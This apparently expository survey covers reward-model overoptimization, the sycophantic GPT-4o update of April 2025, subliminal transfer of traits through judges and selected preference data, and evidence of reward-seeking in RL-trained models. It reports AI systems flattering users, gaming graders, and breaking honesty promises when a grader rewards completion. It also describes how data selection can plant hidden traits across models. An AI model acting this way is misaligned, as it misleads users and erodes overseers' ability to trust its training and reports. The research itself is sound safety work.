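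KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain in reward for each amount of KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to that limit on summaries and safety prompts, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Best-of-N is therefore close to the most efficient way, per unit of KL divergence, to raise a given score, including any part of the score that is mistaken. However, it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest KL divergences.

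### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and trains only on a fixed set of answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than those in the dataset.

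As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to decline almost immediately. IPO, with its fixed target gap, was the least affected. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples doesn't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

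The policy's own answers were never scored during training, so it could not discover overrated text that way. But Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO can still move probability to answers outside the data. The policies also relied on simple features when their capacity was limited. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so length can't have been the only problem.

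### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

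The K part arises because a policy close to the reference model can't be very selective. The log M part arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to justify moving the policy further from the reference model.

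An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of the gold model's judgments. It measured the peak gain of best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M.

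If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, or 500 times as much data, would raise it by only 40 percent. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured increase can differ. The square root is less certain than the slow growth. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √log M when the researchers added noise to the labels. √log M fit better for the larger proxies.

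Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Their curves combine the benefit of more comparisons with the benefit of more varied comparisons. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal policy, but did not train any policies. Every label came from the gold model, with at most random noise added, so the curves don't include the effect of any consistent bias among annotators.

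### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

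This fits the covariance condition, which applies to the combined reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 point higher on the ratings. With weights of 80 percent on the main signal and 20 percent on the ratings, flattery scores 0.6 points lower overall. With weights of 45 and 55 percent, it scores 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy divides the odds of flattery by about 160,000 in the first case and multiplies them by 7.4 in the second. OpenAI has not published its weights, but the example shows how changing them could reverse a behavior even if neither signal changed.

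Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT come from the person who wrote the prompt.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions. Testing whether users like a model can't reveal that it has learned to please them too much, because the test has the same bias as the ratings used in training.

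The case is less conclusive than an experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not reported a comparison with and without the new signal. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

### What ensembles fix and what they leave

A common defense is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all of them also score agreeing answers 0.5 too high. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to 0.22 but leaves the bonus for agreement at 0.5, so at β = 0.25, agreement still rises from 30 to 76 percent.

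Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the quality of the ideal policy for the average reward model. The resulting policy is correct if that average is correct, but it keeps any bias the reward models share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles of reward models help. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them build ensembles whose members were pretrained separately and ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two with separate pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries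 and dialogue.

Because the reward models disagreed in this way, averaging their scores was useful. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries, the average win rate over the starting policy was 85.3 percent with a single model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 percent with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was also most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

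These figures come from a larger reward model that was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a second judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

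Some habits grew just as much with an ensemble of reward models as with a single one. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the human comparisons, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so checking that data would not have revealed a preference for them. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which reduces the opportunities for error.

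Some ensembles subtract a penalty from the score when their members disagree, but this doesn't catch errors that all the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error is harmless if it raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, but the policy can still exploit it if it raises some scores more than others.

Ensembles of judges have the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve mathematics problems from the judgments of several language models, without an answer key. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

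Reward models with more varied origins might share fewer errors. The reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same pretraining text and on the same human comparisons. Combining reward models built on Gemma and Llama could offset some of the opposite leanings that Christian and colleagues found in the two families. But if all the reward models learn from annotators who like to be agreed with, their average score will also favor agreement.

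## How a judge's unstated preferences reach the student

The biases described so far show up in the answers. If a judge favors flattery, a reader can notice that flattering answers become more common. But a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one kind of answer can also change how it responds to unrelated questions. A judge might therefore pass on a preference by scoring text unrelated to that preference.

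### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In *subliminal learning*, a student picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output never refers to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their method. A developer instructs a teacher to be obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tunes a student on the numbers alone. The student then sometimes names cats as its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

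In reviewing work on subliminal learning, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. A toy model with two weights shows why a shared starting point matters. The model answers number questions with the sum of its weights and animal questions with the first weight alone, and both weights start at 0. Training changes the teacher's weights to 3 and 1, so its number output is 4 and its animal output is 3. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to output 4 on number questions will raise both weights equally, to 2 and 2. Its animal output is now 2, two thirds of the teacher's, although it never saw an animal question. If the student's animal answers depended instead on a third weight that its number answers didn't use, it could match the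 teacher's number output and learn nothing about animals.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small changes. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step toward imitating the teacher does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. This holds for the weights as a whole, but a single trait can still move the wrong way. If the teacher's weights were −1 and 3, the student would end at 1 and 1. It would be closer to the teacher overall, but its animal output would have the opposite sign.

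The signal resembles dark knowledge, the information in a teacher's probabilities for answers other than the best one. Many numbers would continue a sequence equally well, so the teacher's choices among them depend on small differences in probability. Those differences reflect the whole network, including the parts that determine which animal it names as its favorite.

### Preference labels from a biased judge

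*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could transmit a preference to a student solely by choosing among texts the student had written. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and a second copy of the same model acted as the judge. The researchers calculated the log-probability that the judge gave each continuation, once with an instruction to love a certain animal and once with a neutral instruction. The continuation whose log-probability increased most under the animal instruction, relative to the neutral one, became the preferred answer, and the one whose log-probability increased least became the rejected answer.

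The researchers then trained the student on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained one student on the same pairs with the labels swapped and another on pairs chosen by a neutral judge. They tested all the students on 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about the student's favorite animal. The first two rows below show the change in preference on the paper's scale, which has no stated unit.

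| | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels, compared with neutral judge | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
| Swapped labels, compared with neutral judge | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |
| Questions where normal labels gave a stronger preference for the animal than swapped labels | 82% | 96% | 52% |

For cats and lions, swapping the labels reversed the shift, which is good evidence that the labels carried the preference. For pandas there was almost no effect. When a biased teacher wrote the number lists itself, the shifts were 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas, so labels sometimes worked about as well as text, or better. But each comparison is between two trained models, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

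Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as carrying a single bit. The procedure can transmit up to 4.3 bits, because choosing a best and a worst answer from five allows 20 outcomes. They also repeated the process, with the trained students writing new lists for the judge. A second round strengthened the effect for all three animals when students imitated the preferred lists, but weakened it for all three under DPO.

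The design favors transfer in two ways. It subtracts the neutral score, which removes everything about the judge except its response to the animal instruction, and it takes the judge's choices from its internal probabilities. When the judge instead had to state which of two lists it preferred, the effect was weaker and often reversed. With a judge instructed to love cats, normal labels did not produce a stronger preference for cats than swapped labels on any of the 50 questions.

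### Transfer through scores alone

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a setup closer to ordinary post-training. They used GRPO to train the students, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Each judge was the student's own starting model, either instructed to love an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. In each run, the student wrote about 20,000 lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimal places. The reward was the log-probability the judge gave each list, with no neutral score subtracted, so these judges did not write ratings either.

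This kind of training shifts a student's animal preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. To separate out the judge's influence, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs with the same initial weights and prompts. One student's judge preferred the first of two animals, and the other student's judge preferred the second. They measured each student's *preference margin*, the average log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, and defined transfer as

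S = ½ × (change in margin under the first judge − change in margin under the second judge)

In one sloth and lemur setting, the margin fell by 0.595 under the sloth judge and by 0.772 under the lemur judge, averaged over eight pairs of runs. Both students moved toward lemurs, but S is +0.089 because the sloth judge's student moved less. So positive transfer doesn't mean that training increased a student's preference for the judge's animal.

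Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings, then excluded two because the starting student broke the list rules too often. They ran between 8 and 28 pairs of students in each of the remaining 46. They found statistically significant transfer in 17 of these, always in the judge's direction, at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent (on average, at most about one in twenty such findings should be false). Six of the 17 used lists of numbers, in which the student could not write any part of an animal's name. The results for the other 29 settings don't rule out transfer.

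The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 means the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7 percent between the paired students. If one student gave both names equal probability, the other would give them probabilities of about 51.7 and 48.3 percent.

Kim and Choi also changed the reward in two of the successful settings. They split each judge's score into the two judges' average and that judge's difference from it, then trained on the average alone. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. This was expected, since both students in a pair now had the same reward. It is more informative that the policies still moved about as far from their starting point as before, which means the large shared part of the score produced most of the movement but none of the detectable transfer.

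Another test replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order. Transfer fell from 0.073 to 0.060 in the first setting and rose from 0.089 to 0.095 in the second, but neither difference was statistically detectable. Eight pairs of runs per setting could easily miss a moderate change, but the ranking alone was clearly enough to transfer the preference.

### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

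Kim and Choi explain when transfer happens by following it through four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behavior. The first two come from an approximation for a single training step:

change in S ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of d × k

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' scores for a list after GRPO standardizes them. The student determines k, which measures how much making the list more likely also raises its preference margin.

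Suppose the elephant judge scores list X 0.1 higher than the tiger judge does (d = 0.1) and list Y 0.1 lower (d = −0.1). If k is 2 for X and −1 for Y, the sum of d × k is 0.3, and the student moves toward elephants. If k is −1 for X and 2 for Y, the same scores move the student toward tigers. If k is 1 for both lists, the sum is 0 and the student moves toward neither. As with sycophancy, the result depends on a covariance with the scores, but here the other variable is k, which is a property of the student's weights and can't be seen in the text.

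*Emission* is the effect of the judge's animal on its scores. It appeared in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges scoring invented words gave higher scores to strings with letters from their animal's name. Judges scoring numbers gave higher scores to larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, but the order of the animals was unrelated to their real sizes.

Much of this came from naming the animal in the instruction, regardless of the attitude expressed toward it. Most of the biases about number size remained when "You love" was changed to "You hate". In six settings chosen for further training, transfer occurred in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention of the animal. Kim and Choi then wrote instructions that named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked. This cut emission to a fifth or less, and transfer was no longer established. A judge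 can therefore hold a preference without passing it on, and some of what these students learned may have been an association with a word more than a liking for an animal.

*Absorption* occurs when the judge favors lists that also move the student's preference, so that d and k tend to have the same sign. Across 35 settings, absorption measured before training correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer. *Transfer* then requires these small pushes to add up over 80 steps. The student's weights and lists change along the way, and a push in one direction can turn into a push in the other, so individual runs were almost unpredictable. The combined pushes over a whole run, calculated with the starting student's values of k, gave the right sign for S in only 55 of 102 pairs.

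The last stage, *behavior*, requires the shift to affect the words the student would use in an answer. One Llama student had an S of 0.089 for sloths over lemurs but did not choose sloths more often. The probability of the capitalized singular name, the form used in a direct answer, had hardly changed. Another Llama student had an S of only 0.027 for warblers over slugs, but the probability of that form did change, and the student's choices shifted slightly.

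Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and found a shift in only two, each of less than one percentage point on the scale used for S. Neither shift was significant after correction for the 12 tests, and Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in one of the two settings. The evidence that these judges changed the student's internal preferences is much stronger than the evidence that they changed what it chose.

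### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi then repeated all 46 settings with the judges swapped, so that a Qwen judge scored the Llama student and a Llama judge scored the Qwen student. They detected no transfer in any setting. They also tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families in eight settings where transfer had occurred, and again detected none. These judges included a Llama judge built on a different model from the Llama student's, so sharing a model family was not enough for transfer.

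These judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favored different lists than the original judge did. The part of their scores that reflected the animal correlated at most 0.12 with the same part of the original judge's scores. In the formula, the values of d were about as large as before but no longer matched the student's values of k.

Across the 46 settings, transfer averaged 0.002 under judges from the other family, compared with 0.016 under the student's own model. The 95 percent interval for the other-family average runs from −0.001 to 0.005, so a small effect remains possible. Judges from different families all favored letters from their animal's name. Among the Qwen settings with invented words, transfer tended to be higher where this shared habit matched the student better, although transfer was not established in any single setting.

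These results apply to text that can't express the preference openly. Christian and colleagues found Llama-based reward models that score "freedom" above "love", and such a model can pass on that ranking to any student that writes both words.

### Judges that prefer rude or harsh answers

A preference for sloths would do little harm, so Kim and Choi repeated the test with less desirable traits. They told judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi tested 12 settings, with 40 pairs of students in each.

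Transfer was established at some point during training in seven settings, and at the end of training in six. In two of those six, both with a Qwen student writing numbers, the student had moved away from the judge's trait. One of these students had a judge that loved being persuasive, and it moved first toward persuasiveness and later away from it. Even a developer who discovers a judge's preference may therefore not guess how it will influence the student.

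The shift reached the students' answers in four of the seven settings. The clearest case was a Qwen student that wrote invented words for a judge that favored harshness. The student became more likely to describe itself as harsh, and the choice implied by its probabilities shifted by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. That choice shifted by no more than one point in any setting. In one of the rudeness settings, the student's preference margin moved toward politeness while its implied choices moved toward rudeness.

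"Answers" here means the probabilities a student gives to statements about its own manner when asked questions such as "What is your style when you reply?" Kim and Choi did not test whether the students became ruder to people who asked them for help.

### Preference pairs that work across models

Specially selected data can carry a trait between different models. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset and write an instruction that describes the behavior they want to plant. They then score each pair by how much the instruction increases a model's preference for the answer already labeled as better:

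score = [ log P(better | instruction) − log P(worse | instruction) ] − [ log P(better) − log P(worse) ]

If an instruction to love elephants raises the better answer's log-probability by 0.03 and lowers the worse one's by 0.01, the pair scores 0.04. Magistrali and colleagues used the same subtraction to label pairs, but here the labels stay the same and the score only determines which pairs to keep.

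*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a lecture by one of the paper's authors, describes the experiments. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters scored the pairs in a public dataset used to train helpful assistants. The researchers kept the top tenth and removed every pair that mentioned the target animal. A student trained on the remaining pairs warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills, when asked about personal budgeting. Other selections made students answer like an evil ruler, or reply in a foreign language after training only on English text.

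Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this as the sum of many weak effects. Almost any pair pushes a given behavior slightly up or down. If 10,000 pairs each push it by 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically about 1, up or down. Keeping only the 5,000 or so that push upward gives a total of 50. They assume that a model's log-probabilities are roughly products of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and answer. If the vectors for prompts and answers are similar in different models, pairs selected with one model will push another the same way.

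The effects carried over to students from other model families, which Hu and colleagues confirmed with selections that made students sycophantic or misaligned. This doesn't contradict Kim and Choi's results, because the experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Hu and colleagues used real conversations, which contain many more cues that different models interpret alike than Kim and Choi's lists of invented words and numbers. Their selection also discards nine tenths of the data to concentrate the signal, whereas Kim and Choi's judges scored every list, and the trait accounted for between 0.4 and 4 percent of their effect on the scores. A judge built on a different model may therefore be much less likely to pass on a trait by accident, but it offers little protection if someone selects the data to plant one.

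### Filtering data and choosing a judge

Removing every mention of a trait from the training data does not prevent these effects. Kim and Choi recorded more than 2.6 million lists of numbers, none of which contained an animal's name. Reading the examples one at a time would not help either, since each has only a slight effect. A filter can even create the problem if the model that decides which pairs to keep has a hidden preference, because its choices could resemble the selection that Aden-Ali and colleagues made on purpose.

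Testing a dataset as a whole is more promising. Hu and colleagues show that, given unlimited unfiltered data, no instruction makes a teacher's output more probable on average than the hidden instruction it received. Their method, SALVE, searches for an instruction that fits the dataset well. It first optimizes a sequence of vectors in place of the instruction, then prompts the model to put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On lists of numbers from teachers with a preference for one animal, 18 of 20 searches produced an instruction that named the right animal. Seven methods that searched directly for the instruction's text never produced such an instruction.

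SALVE also recovered the traits behind selected preference pairs, even when the searching model differed from the one that had selected the pairs. It sometimes found a trait in data that had not changed the student. A positive result therefore shows that the data contain a signal, but not that a student will learn it. These datasets consisted of fixed text and labels, while in reinforcement learning the relevant data are the student's own answers and the judge's scores.

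Kim and Choi's results favor choosing a judge built on a different model from the student. This may have a drawback, since reward models from the student's own line trained it best in the RewardBench 2 experiments, though that may be because they had learned from similar prompts. A judge that has a different base model but trains on the student's answers might offer both advantages, but none of these experiments tested that combination. The KL penalty is not a substitute for using a different base model, because all of Kim and Choi's main runs had one, and transfer occurred even in a setting where the policy barely moved from its starting point.

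Kim and Choi also suggest checking a judge before training. A developer would have the starting student write some answers, instruct the judge to favor a trait and then its opposite, and measure emission and absorption from the two sets of scores. In the tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three settings with the weakest absorption were the only ones that showed no transfer at any step. But in the 46 animal settings, absorption predicted whether transfer would be established with only 57 percent accuracy, which is worse than the 61 percent achieved by always predicting that transfer would not be established. The check also covers only traits the developer thinks to name.

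## Behavior that neither the designers nor the reward model asked for

Overoptimization, sycophancy and hidden preferences all originate in the teacher's scores. Training can also produce behavior that the teacher never scored highly, because developers can reward a policy only for what it writes on the training prompts. Its behavior on other prompts depends on what it learned from earning those rewards, and policies that learned different things can give the same answers in training.

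### Many dispositions earn the same score

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. If the tests are thorough, each disposition below earns the full reward.

| Disposition | Thorough tests | Tests that miss something the user asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | Correct program | Includes what the user asked for |
| Make the tests pass | Correct program | May leave it out |
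| Do whatever the grader seems to reward | Correct program | Leaves it out if only the tests seem to count |

More training on thorough tests cannot separate these dispositions. Simpler systems have the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray.

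*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which disposition will emerge based on how well the resulting behavior does in training and how likely the disposition was beforehand. When several dispositions do equally well, which one emerges depends on the starting model. An early lead can also grow, which *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls a "rich-get-richer" effect.

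The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in GRPO. In each batch of training, a behavior gains

change in log weight = c × p × A

where p is the share of answers that show the behavior, A is their average standardized score within the group, and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose 20 percent of answers come from one disposition and 1 percent from another, and both kinds score half a standard deviation above the rest. A is then about 0.4 for both, so the first gains 0.08c and the second 0.004c. The more common disposition pulls further ahead although the rewards are identical. The ideal policy would have kept the ratio between them at 20 to 1.

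The Beam developers compared predicted and actual gains in 318 training runs. They found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict the gains, and that adding its advantage under the reward improved the predictions. Some behaviors became much more or less common during training. However, the prediction formula needs a count of the answers that show the behavior, and nobody can separately count dispositions that produce the same text.

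### Whether reward becomes the goal

One possible disposition is reward-seeking, which means pursuing reward itself. It differs from *reward hacking*, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that lead to high reward. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles because this earns points is hacking its reward, but it is not reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model might also consider faking its test results, then solve the problem properly because it thinks a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, so good behavior alone does not rule out reward-seeking.

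In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting very capable policies to care about reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would qualify only if it reliably preferred the reward to the pizza.

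The argument rests on how algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO use reward. Each update strengthens whatever computations produced a high-scoring answer, and the policy does not need to receive the score as input or represent its existence. If a model solved a problem by checking each step carefully, the update strengthens careful checking. It strengthens reasoning about reward only if that reasoning helped produce the answer.

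Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a learned model of the environment to plan. The argument also does not cover best-of-N sampling at deployment, where the reward model picks every answer, so the combined system optimizes for a high score regardless of the language model's own disposition.

Turner shows that training on rewards does not automatically produce reward-seeking. But a capable model may sometimes reason about its grader, and if the resulting answers score higher, the updates will strengthen that reasoning. *Physics of RL* examines when this would happen often enough for such reasoning to dominate. It accepts that a model could in principle earn perfect rewards by memorizing good actions for every training environment, without any concept of reward.

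Its toy model divides answers into those that rely on reasoning about reward and those that rely on environment-specific skills. Three quantities change during training: how often the policy reasons about reward, its score when it does, and its score when it doesn't. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the policy uses it. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant in two ways. It may start with higher scores and stay ahead long enough to displace the other approach, or it may start with equal scores and improve faster.

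Training in many environments favors whichever approach transfers better between them. Suppose practice in one environment improves reward-seeking 10 percent as much in every other environment, but local skills only 1 percent as much. With 11 environments, reward-seeking improves at 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 times its single-environment speed, and local skills at only 1.1 times theirs. Dividing a fixed amount of training among the 11 environments slows both by the same factor, so reward-seeking keeps its relative advantage.

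In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the number of environments needed for it to dominate by about the same factor. The result also held in simulations where some environments resembled each other more than others, as long as reward-seeking scored higher on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

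Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

Whether this will happen to a given model depends on whether the toy model's assumptions hold for it. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety might favor general competence more than thinking about graders. Another objection is that if a policy still needs the local skill to produce what the grader rewards, reasoning about the grader is extra work, which the toy model leaves out. However, the toy model also assumes that getting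 better at doing a task directly does not help the reward-seeking approach. *Physics of RL* calls this assumption unrealistic and notes that allowing such help would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

Even if the argument is right, training could produce motivations other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, with no particular reason to expect it over the others. The theory identifies conditions under which reward-seeking should spread, but experiments are needed to establish whether real training meets them.

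### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. This definition is narrower than Turner's, under which a reward optimizer need not represent reward at all. Reward-seeking can also vary between situations, so a model might seek reward when programming but not in conversation.

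A model that fits the definition acts on its beliefs about the grader, so changing those beliefs should change what it does. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. They kept the preference out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a direct statement or recognize a test. The documents did not show any AI system acting on the preference, because the model could then have learned the behavior by imitation.

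The researchers' first design changed a model's beliefs about one authority at a time. They tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain programming style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. A preference attributed to any authority had about the same effect, so the test could not identify which authority a model had been trained to please.

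The successful design sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(users prefer f), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, half about one authority and half about the other. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to satisfy the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, the largest shifts in behavior on short Python tasks favored the authority it had been trained to satisfy.

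They then applied it to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. The first experiments were about matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favor rose from early to late checkpoints, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read.

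In a further experiment, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking its promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
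|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint often broke its promise before reading any of the documents. Its behavior hardly changed when it learned that the grader rewards completion, but changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on which behavior it thought would score well. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it originally did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty is enough to reduce broken promises, which is a good reason to compare the two conditions with each other rather than with the original model.

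Training a model to reward-hack had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Some of this also appears in models' written reasoning. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training, evidence that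 the representation was helping it score well.

The o3 results come from a single run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would have. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the results on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project on one model. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how much reinforcement learning a model has had, or on how much it knows about graders. The current evidence supports a rise in reward-seeking in o3, but does not establish that training on rewards generally causes one.

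Where reward-seeking does occur, developers cannot count on more of the same training to remove it. A policy that correctly predicts what its grader will reward receives full reward, so training does not correct its reward-seeking. Penalizing a bad action may teach it only that the grader penalizes that action in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against misbehavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

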